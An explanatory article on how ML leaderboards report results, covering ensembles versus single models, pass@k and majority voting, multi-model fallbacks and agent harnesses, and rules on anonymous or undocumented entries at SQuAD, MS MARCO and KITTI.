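Because of ties, the top ten places hold 14 entries, all of them ensembles. The best single model, from the Chinese company YITU, is in 11th place with 92.5, only 0.7 points below the leader. It scores higher than Google's ALBERT ensemble, but a reader who looked at just the top ten would miss it.

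Better single models have overtaken the old ensembles on the older SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard, where the eight highest entries are all single models. The leader, LG's ANNA from July 2021, scored 95.7, compared with 93.2 for BERT's seven-system ensemble from October 2018.

### What separate listing makes easier to see

Comparing a single model with an ensemble can hide a new method's contribution, as Retro-Reader, a reading method from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows. Built on ALBERT, it scored 0.5 points above ordinary ALBERT when both were single models and 0.4 points above when both were ensembles, so the method probably helped. But the single Retro-Reader model scored 0.8 points below the ordinary ALBERT ensemble, and that comparison alone would suggest that the method did harm.

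Another reason is that ensembles take more computation. An ensemble of seven equally large models needs about seven times as much computation for each question as one of them. Building it also takes more, since the team has to train the members and often some candidates that it rejects. ALBERT's developers considered between 6 and 17 saved versions of the model, depending on the task, and used development scores to choose the members of each ensemble.

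Labelling a system as a single model or an ensemble is a poor substitute for reporting how much computation it uses, because single models also differ greatly in size. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, replacing the smallest version of ALBERT with the largest, both single models, raised F1 on the development set from 82.0 to 88.4, about five times the gain from their best ensemble. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the MS MARCO leaderboards likewise rank systems only by the quality of their search results. The organisers had discussed adding model size, training cost and response time, but had not done so.

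### The Netflix Prize

The best-known case of ensembles dominating a leaderboard is the Netflix Prize. In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Entrants received about 100 million ratings, each from one to five stars, and had to predict 2.8 million more. They could submit predictions once a day. Much as Kaggle does, Netflix split the withheld ratings, using half (the quiz set) for the public scores and half (the test set) to decide the winner.

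The measure was root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Lower is better. Cinematch scored 0.9513, and a team needed 0.8563 on the quiz set to qualify for the prize.

After a year, a team from AT&T Research called BellKor had improved on Cinematch by 8.43% and won an interim prize. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), an account from inside Netflix, reports that the team's solution combined 107 algorithms and took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix looked at the two best algorithms, which scored 0.8914 and 0.8990 alone. A weighted sum of the two scored 0.88, an improvement on Cinematch of about 7.5%, or almost nine-tenths of the gain from all 107.

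If the two algorithms were weighted about equally, these figures and the variance formula also imply that their errors had a correlation of roughly 0.93. Some of that correlation was unavoidable, because both algorithms were predicting the same ratings and people do not rate films consistently.

As progress slowed, teams began to look for models that would improve the mixture, even if they were bad by themselves. Sill (2010), in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, describes one that used only the day of the week on which a customer rated a film. It performed horribly alone, but people gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays, and perhaps no other model in the mixture accounted for that.

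The eventual winners made this into a procedure. In *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009), each new model trains until its mixture with all the earlier models stops improving. The mixture became more accurate, though the individual models often became less so. The winners also combined the models using an ensemble of programs instead of a single one. *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender* likewise found that a large ensemble of such programs outperformed the best single one at combining predictions from several kinds of film-rating model.

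The winners even used the leaderboard to choose the weights. Let $y$ be the hidden ratings and $x$ one model's predictions, both measured from their averages. To find the best weights by ordinary regression, a team needs the sum of $xy$ over the quiz set, which seems to require the hidden ratings. But

$$\sum xy = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum y^2 + \sum x^2 - \sum (y-x)^2\right].$$

The teams knew the variance of the hidden ratings, which gives the first term. They could estimate the second closely from their own predictions, and work out the third from the RMSE that Netflix reported for each submission. They could therefore use the leaderboard to fit the mixture to ratings that nobody outside Netflix had seen.

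Töscher and colleagues estimated that fitting weights for 800 sets of predictions in the ordinary way would make the quiz RMSE look about 0.0007 better than the test RMSE. They used a more cautious form of regression that reduced the effect by about 0.0003. The remaining distortion was still several times the final gap between the top two teams.

Teams merged with each other as well as combining models. Sill joined the Grand Prize Team, which admitted anyone who could improve its score and promised newcomers two-thirds of the prize in proportion to their contributions. An improvement of 0.0001 was worth almost $7,000. On 26 June 2009 a merger of three leading teams, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, reached 0.8558, and the rules gave everyone else one more month. Most of its remaining rivals then merged as The Ensemble, with about 30 members and thousands of models. Sill described their best solution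 as "a blend of blends of blends of blends".

The Ensemble finished ahead of BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos on the quiz set, with 0.8553 against 0.8554. Both teams scored 0.8567 on the test set, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

Netflix never put the full winning solution into service. In a statement that FlowingData (2012) quoted, the company wrote that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Its business had also shifted mainly to streaming films, and it had data on what people watched as well as how they rated it. The prize was still useful to Netflix, which adopted the two algorithms from the first year after adapting them to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and was still using them in 2013.

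Lin and colleagues argue that the contest was no longer useful for driving scientific advances by the end, when teams were merging to build huge ensembles. Sill's account is more favourable. In the final stretch, one of the winning teams used rating dates to work out which films people had watched long before rating them. This made predictions noticeably more accurate, because some films get better ratings immediately after viewing and others get better ratings later. Teams kept making such discoveries, but the final scores did not show how much of a team's progress came from them and how much from adding models.

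### Combining other teams' entries

A team can also build an ensemble without training anything, if it can get its rivals' predictions. Lin and colleagues describe a participant who combines the top entries on a leaderboard and returns to first place by adding each strong new entry as it appears. They consider this scientifically uninteresting and also a form of tuning on the test set, because the participant uses test scores to decide which entries to include.

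To prevent it, the MS MARCO organisers have teams encrypt their submissions and do not publish them afterwards. Outside researchers therefore lose a resource like TREC's open archive of past submissions, which they have used for many studies of how to evaluate search systems. The organisers decided that the risk was greater for a leaderboard that is still accepting entries.

When submissions are public, researchers can combine them to outscore the best single entry. This happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. In January 2025 *CodeMonkeys* (2025) combined the proposed fixes from its own system with those from the top four leaderboard entries. The best of the five systems, which had been at the top of the leaderboard, had solved 62.8% of the problems. A program that chose one of the five fixes for each problem solved 66.2%.

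At least one of the five fixes was correct for 80.8% of the problems, so the program that chose among them still picked a wrong fix for many problems that had a correct one. Better ways to choose would be useful, and public entries are good material for studying them. *TestGRAD* (2026) studies this using six public SWE-bench submissions, the best of which solved 79.2%. It reports its gain over the best submission, so readers can see how much the method of choosing added, which they couldn't see from a leaderboard row with only the final score.

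### The case for ranking ensembles

Someone who needs correct answers has little reason to care whether they came from one model or seven, as long as the system is fast and cheap enough. Netflix put a mixture of two algorithms into service but rejected the much larger one because of the engineering involved. That is a reason to take engineering effort into account, not to exclude ensembles.

Ranking only single models can also undervalue a method that works differently from the others. The Caltech professor Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who used the Netflix data in a course, combined all his students' programs into one solution. To encourage unusual approaches, he graded each team on how much its program improved the combined result and ignored its individual score. The day-of-week model would have ranked near the bottom of a table of single models, even though it could help an ensemble more than another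 copy of the leading method.

### Single models that resemble ensembles

The distinction between ensembles and single models is harder to apply when one model contains several parts, or when a team used several models to make it. Three common techniques create this difficulty in different ways.

A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel subnetworks, called experts, in some of its layers. A small component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The experts learn together in one training run, and none of them can answer a question without the rest of the network, so the whole network counts as a single model. Its total number of parameters can overstate how much computation it needs, because it uses only some of them for each piece of text.

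Weight averaging starts with several trained copies of a network and averages their parameters, number by number, to make one new network. For a simple linear predictor, this gives exactly the same output as an ensemble that averages the predictions:

$$\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2} \cdot x = \frac{w_1 \cdot x + w_2 \cdot x}{2}.$$

Averaging the weights of several neural networks usually gives a different result from averaging their predictions, because the networks are not linear. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks tends to produce one that does not work. The technique is more successful when the copies started from the same pretrained model and have stayed similar. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than one copy and fits the usual definition of a single model, but the team has had to train several.

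Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger model or an ensemble, the teacher. The student often keeps part of the teacher's advantage and takes much less compute to run. Pragmatic Theory, one of the Netflix teams, did something similar by hand. According to Sill, the team designed a single model that captured effects found by many simpler ones. It scored 0.8713, about the same as the mixture of more than 100 models that had won the first interim prize.

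If separate listing is meant to show how much computation a system needs to run, a distilled student belongs with the single models, but if it is meant to credit new methods, readers also need to know about the teacher. The SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard lists a single model called "albert+KD+transfer+twopass", in which "KD" probably stands for knowledge distillation. It scored 91.9, a full point above the ordinary single ALBERT, but its row does not name a teacher or link to a paper, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from an ensemble.

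## What counts as a single model when a system samples many answers or calls several models?

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A developer can therefore get something like an ensemble from one trained model by asking it a question 64 times and taking the most common answer. Only one model needs training, but the vote takes about 64 times as much computing as a single answer. SQuAD's labels, "single model" and "ensemble", do not cover this case, nor do they cover a service that passes some questions to a second model or an agent whose score depends on the software around it.

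### Four ways to score repeated answers

Suppose a model gets a certain question right 40% of the time. Its score for one attempt, written pass@1, is 40%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If the attempts are independent, all five fail with probability $0.6^5$, so pass@5 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 = 0.922.$$

Evaluators do not know the true 40%, so they generate a batch of $n$ answers and count the number $c$ that are right. The usual estimate comes from a paper on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, it is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the batch include a right one:

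$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If a batch of ten has four right answers, six of the 252 ways to draw five contain no right answer, so the estimate is 97.6%. It is above 92.2% because this batch happened to contain exactly four right answers. Other batches would contain two or six, and over many batches the estimates average 92.2%. Tang and colleagues' estimate of the best development score also draws without replacement, for the same reason.

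A majority vote, also called consensus or self-consistency, returns the most common of the $k$ answers. Developers write "cons@64" for a vote over 64. Whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a vote over five is right only 32% of the time, and a vote over 64 about 5%. If the wrong answers are instead spread evenly over six alternatives, each gets 10% of the votes, and a vote over 64 is almost always right. With enough votes, a model's score on a whole test approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is correct.

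The fourth method, best-of-k, uses a scoring model to choose one answer. It also works for computer programs, where voting is difficult because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Its score cannot exceed pass@k, since the scoring model can only choose from the answers it receives. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) treats pass@8 as the maximum for a model that selects from eight answers.

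OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows how much a model's score can depend on the number of answers sampled and how the final one is chosen. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, the model o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem. It scored 83% with a vote over 64 answers and 93% when a learned scorer chose from 1,000 answers.

The vote helped much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt and 78.0% with 64. On the biology questions, the vote lowered its score from 69.2% to 68.4%. The earlier o1-preview scored 73.3% on GPQA Diamond with one attempt and 78.3% with a vote. A table comparing o1-preview's score with a vote to o1's score with one attempt would therefore rank the weaker model first.

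### Why pass@k is not the accuracy a user gets

A user who asks the 40% model for five answers has a 92% chance of getting at least one right answer, but may not know which one is right. Picking one of the five at random brings the chance back to 40%. For this reason, *Population-Evolve* (2025) calls pass@k an "oracle baseline", where an oracle is someone who already knows the answer.

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) subtracts the vote's accuracy from pass@k, the share of questions with at least one right answer among k samples, to measure how often voting misses a right answer. The program that chose among five systems' fixes on SWE-bench also had this kind of shortfall, of 14.6 points.

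A model that reads all the candidate answers can recover some correct answers that a vote would discard. *HeavySkill* (2026) tested this on 10,000 questions, with 16 answers to each from a small reasoning model. When more than half of the candidate answers were right, the final answer was right over 98% of the time. The method also produced the right answer to many questions on which most of the candidate answers were wrong.

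Pass@k describes practical performance when something outside the model can check the answers, such as a program's tests. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points when a selection method chose which 50 programs to submit. Choosing them at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, it scored 362, because the contest's judging system identified the programs that worked.

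Someone who automates a task may care whether the model succeeds on all k attempts, which pass^k measures, rather than on at least one, which pass@k measures. For the 40% model, the probability of five successes in a row is $0.4^5$, or 1%. The same model can therefore score 1% on pass^5, 40% on pass@1 and 92% on pass@5 for the same question, and readers may overlook the difference in notation.

### The dispute over Grok 3

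In February 2025 xAI released two reasoning models, Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which means that the most common of 64 answers to each question was graded. xAI's charts put these 64-answer scores beside single-attempt scores for rival models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at its high effort setting. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) lists the scores.

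| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | – |

Of the three models, o3-mini ranks first and Grok 3 last when each gets one attempt. The order reverses when xAI's models are scored by a vote over many sampled answers while o3-mini still gets one attempt.

LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces the posts from both companies. On 20 February Boris Power of OpenAI wrote that the Grok team had incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and that o3-mini was better in every test. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used".

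Babuschkin was right about how the charts were drawn, since OpenAI's o1 announcement had also used solid bars for single attempts and shading for 64-answer votes. However, that announcement compared OpenAI's own models and gave both scores for each on AIME. xAI's chart gave no vote score for o3-mini, so readers could not compare it with Grok 3 on that basis. xAI disclosed its method, and 93.3% was a real result, but that score did not show that Grok 3 was the better model. The single-attempt scores support Power's claim on AIME but cannot establish it for every test.

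### Single and multiple attempts in reports from 2026

Developers still publish both kinds of score. In January 2026, the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) introduced a model from the Chinese company Meituan with an optional "heavy mode". In this mode, the model writes several answers in parallel, and a summary model reads them and writes the final answer. The summary model can be the same model or a different one, so the system may use one trained model or two.

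Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a similar "Contemplating mode", in which several agents work on a problem at once. This mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam. *Life After Llama* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% in the model's ordinary Thinking mode.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports pass@1 and pass@4 for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code.

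| Model and test | Ordinary score | Score with more attempts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat, IMO-AnswerBench | 78.6 | 86.8 (heavy mode) | 8.2 |
| LongCat, AMO-Bench in Chinese | 56.8 | 67.5 (heavy mode) | 10.7 |
| LongCat, GPQA Diamond | 80.5 | 85.2 (heavy mode) | 4.7 |
| Muse Spark, Humanity's Last Exam | 39.9 | 58 (parallel agents) | 18.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0 | 99.2 (any of four) | 11.2 |
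| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9 | 68.7 (any of four) | 12.8 |

The Muse Spark gap is the least certain, because two organisations measured the two scores and may have used different settings.

In heavy mode, LongCat scores 86.8 on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems. This is the highest score in its row, 0.1 above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In ordinary mode, LongCat would be fifth of the seven models with scores. This resembles the Grok 3 comparison, but the table shows both of LongCat's scores and marks the heavy-mode score with a symbol. Another symbol marks competing models that could not run code during the test, as LongCat could.

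The same table labels its ordinary mathematics scores "Avg@4" or "Avg@16", meaning averages over 4 or 16 attempts. Averaging makes the estimate of pass@1 more precise but does not tend to raise it, so "Avg@16" and "pass@16" measure different things.

The SRE-Bench scores also show why the calculation for one question does not apply to a whole test. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving every task, it would solve 96% of them within four attempts. It solved 68.7%, because some tasks were easy for it and others it could not solve however often it tried. Its score with four attempts was still well below GPT-6 Astra's with one, so the number of attempts changes the size of Astra's lead here but not the ranking.

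### Services that use more than one model

Some services use a router to send each question to one of several complete models, whereas the router inside a mixture-of-experts model chooses among parts of a single model. Suppose one model gets 90% of mathematics questions and 60% of law questions right, and another does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 75%. A router that always sends a question to the model that is better at its subject scores 90%, with only one model answering each question.

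A fallback is a special case in which a second model answers only when the first does not. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has safety filters that screen questions about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions the filters caught. Developers who used the API received a refusal unless they turned on the fallback.

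Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with the fallback and ranked it first on its Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. It scored 64.9, about five points ahead of the best model from another company. The system fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks.

Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, objected to the firm ranking such services alongside single models. The reply was that the index measures services.

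Artificial Analysis' own definitions give Delangue some support. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* presents the index as a way to compare language models. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* defines the "systems" that the firm tests as the computing equipment that runs a model, which is different from a product that combines several models. However, a score for Fable 5 without its filters would measure something the public could not use.

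The fallback's effect depends on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 on its own came second, more than seven points behind. If it did as well on those questions as on the rest, it contributed about four points to Fable 5's score, and Fable 5 would still have come first without them.

The fallback made much more difference on GPQA Diamond. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5: 93.18% with the fallback, which ranked second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about two-fifths of the right answers in the higher score. Yet the two versions of Vals AI's overall index were almost identical, at 75.14% and 74.92%, so readers could not have seen the problem from the average.

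Scoring only the questions that Fable 5 answered itself would not fully solve this, because its filters removed particular subjects, so the remaining questions may be easier or harder. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, dealt with this by comparing models on the same subset. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help, it passed 22.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. Evaluators had to search the logs to find those tasks, because Anthropic's coding software recorded the switch there and not in the answer.

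A week after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the leader as Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback". It labels the later Fable 5.1 similarly but adds the effort setting, as in "(Max, Default Fallback)". It describes that release as five "models", one for each combination of settings, although they share a name and differ in how much work the model does before answering. Their cost per task varies by a factor of up to 2.9.

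The label still doesn't show how often the second model answered. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the fallback produced about 4% of the output text. The earlier figure of 8% was a share of tasks, so the two cannot be compared.

### The software around an agent

An agent works in steps, such as searching the web, reading a page and choosing what to search for next. The software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, determines which tools the model can use, what information it can keep between steps and when it has to stop.

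Software that manages a model's history can change its score a great deal. LongCat scored 56.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, without such software. The same model scored 73.1% after its developers added software that summarised the history when it grew too long and restarted the search after too many steps.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, produced a larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at $19,000. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

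TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, and a footnote explained Astra's harness. TNW points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without saying so. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the advertised gap come from changing Astra's harness.

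OpenAI had already described the effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). If Sol's score of 7.8% also tripled with the better harness, it would be about 23%, still far behind Astra's. OpenAI argues that the two settings match real use and were not designed for this test. That is a good reason to publish the 99.9%, since customers can use the same settings, but a comparison between models should give both models those settings.

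Most SWE-bench entries combine a language model with an agent, so two entries can contain the same model and have different scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified and used the word "model" for the whole entry, including any agent software. In 2025 SWE-bench's maintainers added a separate table, "Bash Only", in which every language model works through the same simple agent program. Readers can use that table to choose a language model, while the main one is more useful for choosing a complete coding system.

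A shared harness may suit one model better than another. Artificial Analysis runs every model through its own agent program on a test of office work, with the same tools and a limit of 500 steps. This removes differences in software, but a model that depends on features of its maker's harness may do worse than it would for a customer. Publishing results from both a shared harness and the maker's preferred one, as ARC Prize did for Astra, lets readers see how much the score depends on the software.

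### What a row should state

A leaderboard row should state how many attempts the system made at each question and how it chose the final answer. A user who has no way to check the answers could get the accuracy reported for "64 attempts, majority vote" but not for "64 attempts, any success". The row should also name every model that contributed, the share of questions each one answered, the agent software, and the effort setting. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra reports the highest score at any effort level, so a model's scores may come from different settings.

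Leaderboards should report cost beside the score because it includes work that the other labels may miss, such as rejected answers and calls to a second model. Response time is a poor substitute because it can miss the computing power used by extra agents running in parallel. Meta promotes parallel agents partly because they improve answers without making users wait much longer. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis has reported the average cost, time and amount of text per task for every model.

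A full leaderboard row for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam would list a score of 53%, one attempt per question, no voting, Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions, and a total cost of about $2,200. Artificial Analysis published all of these details, but a reader who saw only the model's name and score would miss the rest.

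## What is lost when a leading entry is anonymous or has no paper?

A leaderboard row gives a score and a name, but often little about how the team achieved the score, and some rows don't identify the team either. Such rows were common at the top of Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 table, in a copy whose newest entry dates from September 2023. Of the first 20 rows, 19 are ensembles and one is a single model. Three rows link to research papers, but only to two different ones, on Retro-Reader and ALBERT. Two more rows link to a company's home page, and the other 15 have no link. One row lists its team as "Anonymous", and another names no team.

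An entry without a link may still have a paper. Further down the table, the rows for the language models XLNet and ELECTRA have no link, although both have well-known papers. But a reader who wants to know how the first-place system works can search only for its name, "IE-Net (ensemble)", and the team name, "RICOH_SRCB_DML".

### What a score alone cannot tell other researchers

A score does not show what caused an improvement. A team called QIANXIN scored 93.0 F1 with "SA-Net on Albert", 0.8 points above Google's ALBERT ensemble. The gain may come from SA-Net, which the table does not describe, but QIANXIN may also have combined more models or used more training data. Different systems can have the same name. "ALBERT + DAAF + Verifier (ensemble)" scored 92.4 in November 2019 and 92.8 in March 2020, and the table does not explain what changed.

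The uncertainty is greater for coding agents, whose scores depend on both a language model and the agent software around it. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify both parts for 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified. Only 61 entries had a single usable model label, and some of those labels used different names for the same model. Entries that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine different agents solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points, whereas the 30 highest entries on the leaderboard span only 8.8 points. If one of those 30 doesn't name its model or its agent, a reader cannot tell which of the two accounts for its high score.

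Naming both the model and the agent may still not be enough to explain a score. Three entries from different dates paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an agent from the software company EPAM, and they solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Readers also cannot subtract a fixed amount for the agent's contribution. EPAM's agent solved 95 more tasks than a rival, SWE-agent, when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. Teams chose what to submit, so differences in effort may explain part of these gaps.

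Without a description, outsiders cannot check the training data either. Extra public data, which SQuAD allowed, raised BERT's development F1 on SQuAD 1.1 by 0.2 to 0.4. IE-Net's lead over the best entry with a linked paper is 0.24, so extra data alone could account for a lead of that size. Outsiders also cannot check for contamination, which means test questions or answers in the training data.

Stanford ran the submitted systems itself, so readers have good reason to believe the scores. IE-Net's row shows that a system can reach 93.2 F1 on these questions, but it does not help another researcher build such a system or find out whether it works on other questions.

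Researchers who develop a new method also need earlier systems to compare it with. They can retrain ALBERT with the same data and number of models as their own system, or run it on a different test, but they can only copy IE-Net's score.

### Which score does a new paper have to beat?

Suppose a team builds a single model that scores 92.3 on SQuAD 2.0. The best single model with a linked paper, a version of Retro-Reader, scores 92.1. Two single models without linked papers score 92.4 and 92.5, so the team has the single-model record only if those two are excluded.

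Anonymous and unpublished entries should count when a team claims the highest score, because they were tested on the same questions under the same conditions, and anyone could refute a claim that ignored them by looking at the leaderboard. But a reviewer who accepts only papers that beat these entries requires researchers to outperform systems they cannot study. The easiest way may be to use a larger model, or an ensemble if the comparison rules allow one, and either could get a higher score without showing that the new idea works.

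A better test of a method compares the same base model with and without it, as the table allows for Retro-Reader and ALBERT. A gain is evidence for the method even if undocumented systems scored higher. A paper can report this comparison along with the top score in the public table, the date, and whether the leader has a public description. Devlin and colleagues did part of this in the BERT paper by listing nlnet and QANet, which lacked up-to-date descriptions.

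### How teams tested the MS MARCO leaderboards in secret

Anonymity causes a further problem if teams can see their scores before deciding whether to give their names. Lin and colleagues saw this happen on the MS MARCO leaderboards. A submission would arrive from an organisation with an uninformative name, such as an ambiguous acronym, and sometimes from a "burner" account created for the purpose. If it scored well, the team would ask the organisers to change the name, or would submit again under its real one.

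First place brought prestige, and a poor result could embarrass a well-known company or university. Teams that tested in secret could claim their successes and leave their failures under an unrecognised name. Companies have also tested unreleased models on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, without publishing every result.

Extra accounts can also defeat a limit on submissions. If each account may submit two runs a month, a team with three accounts gets six. (A run is a system's ranked list of search results for every query.)

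Outsiders can rarely tell whether two entries come from the same team. On SQuAD 2.0, a system called FPNet appears on 5 February 2021 under the name "YuYang" and 16 days later under "Ant Service Intelligence Team", with a score 0.28 points higher. One team may have submitted twice, or two teams may have given their systems the same name.

The MS MARCO organisers can no longer work out who made some of the early anonymous entries to their passage-ranking leaderboard, and they do not have the submitted runs for some entries. They had not anticipated the problem and had no coherent policy on anonymity until around the end of 2020. The leaderboard opened in 2018 and took submissions by email for almost three years. Of the 161 submissions they had processed by April 2022, only 35 came through a newer system with consistent records.

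### The rules that followed

MS MARCO no longer allows permanently anonymous entries. A team may ask for an embargo, during which its row reads "Anonymous", but it must identify itself to the organisers when it submits. The embargo protects blind review, because a reviewer could otherwise look up a paper's score on the leaderboard and find the team's name beside it. An embargo can last up to nine months, and the organisers consider extensions only in exceptional cases.

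Publishing a team's name when its embargo ends removes most of the benefit of testing in secret. The team can see its score before the public knows its name, but it cannot disown a bad result. SQuAD's leaderboard has no comparable limit on anonymity in practice. More than two dozen of its SQuAD 2.0 rows list the team as "Anonymous", including some that had been there since December 2018.

A team must also give an informative name that states its organisation and the group within it, and the organisers expect a web search for that description to identify the team. The submitter may still use a throwaway account, as long as the accompanying details name the team.

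MS MARCO lets each team submit at most two runs in any 30 days, with no near-duplicates, but the organisers found it difficult to decide what counts as a team. Separate groups within a company count as separate teams, so a company with five such groups could submit ten runs in 30 days. The organisers could not ban teams with members in common, because a senior researcher may work on several unrelated projects, and they do not ask large teams to list every member. They settle unclear cases individually. Scripts could process submissions automatically, but an organiser starts them by hand to check whether the team has followed the rules.

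A submission must also contain a run on the development queries. The answers to those queries are public, so the team could score the run itself, but the organisers require it to check that nothing has gone wrong. The leaderboard shows the development score next to the test score. For an entry without a paper, the gap between the two scores is one of the few clues to how the system behaves.

Finally, a script encrypts each submission. It encrypts the team's files with a random key it generates, then encrypts that key with the organisers' public key. Only the organisers have the matching private key.

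None of these rules requires a paper. The submission form asks for links to a paper and code if they exist, and the organisers give no guidance on how to describe the model. Descriptions range from informative to whimsical. A team can therefore follow every rule without revealing anything about its method.

### How openness can help everyone tune to the test

The organisers keep runs secret because they think openness can damage a leaderboard that is still accepting entries. Lin and colleagues write that "reproducibility is potentially an enemy of scientific validity" in this setting. If the leading team shares its code, others can confirm that the method works, but they can also submit variations that win by luck.

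Teams that start from the same code can also watch which changes raise other teams' test scores and adopt the successful ones. Twenty teams that each submit two runs a month get 40 scores a month from the same hidden answers, even though every team stays within the submission limit. Together they may tune to the test without intending to.

Published runs would leak information in another way. A passage that most of the strongest systems rank first for a query is probably relevant, so a team could use old runs as a rough answer key. A single score reveals much less, because each of the 6,837 test queries can change the average by at most about 0.00015, and the leaderboard shows only three decimal places.

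The organisers considered a more open system in which teams would submit a Docker image that could rerun their whole entry, and they built a prototype for one leaderboard. Researchers told them that the idea was good in principle but that they would not make time for it, and the organisers expected companies to object to releasing private models and data. The organisers also worried that if anyone could easily rerun the entries, it would be trivial to choose models by their test scores.

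It is uncertain how much openness distorted the ranking. Lin and colleagues describe behaviour that worried them, but they do not measure its effect on scores. They are somewhat reassured by an earlier analysis in which the ranking stayed stable when the test queries were resampled many times. That is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on a few lucky queries, but it cannot rule out tuning, because every resampled query comes from the set that teams may have tuned to. In most of the contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied, such tuning had little effect.

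SWE-bench publishes which tasks each entry solved, so Liu and colleagues could study 254 entries without running any models. They had to exclude ten others that reported only a total score. Only the organisers could do a similar study of MS MARCO.

SWE-bench's tasks and tests are already public, so publishing detailed results reveals less than it would for MS MARCO, whose answers are hidden. A leaderboard with hidden answers could still release old runs after replacing its test set. Lin and colleagues had discussed introducing a new test set every quarter but had not introduced one by 2022.

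### Deleting entries that have no paper

KITTI, a group of computer-vision tests for self-driving cars, has much stricter rules on documentation. Every two months, the organisers delete any entry more than six months old that is anonymous or has no linked paper. An undocumented entry can therefore stay on the leaderboard for about eight months at most. If peer review takes longer than that, the team has to submit again once the paper is accepted.

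KITTI also accepts only methods that differ enough from earlier work to make a separate peer-reviewed paper, which rules out student projects and small modifications. The organisers ask teams to apply only once they have experimental results and a particular conference in mind, and they review each application by hand.

If Stanford applied the deletion rule to SQuAD 2.0, 17 of the first 20 rows would disappear, and Retro-Reader would move into first place with 92.98. New papers would no longer have to compete with old systems that nobody can study. But readers would lose the evidence that some system had reached 93.2, and companies that do not publish their methods could not keep a place in the table.

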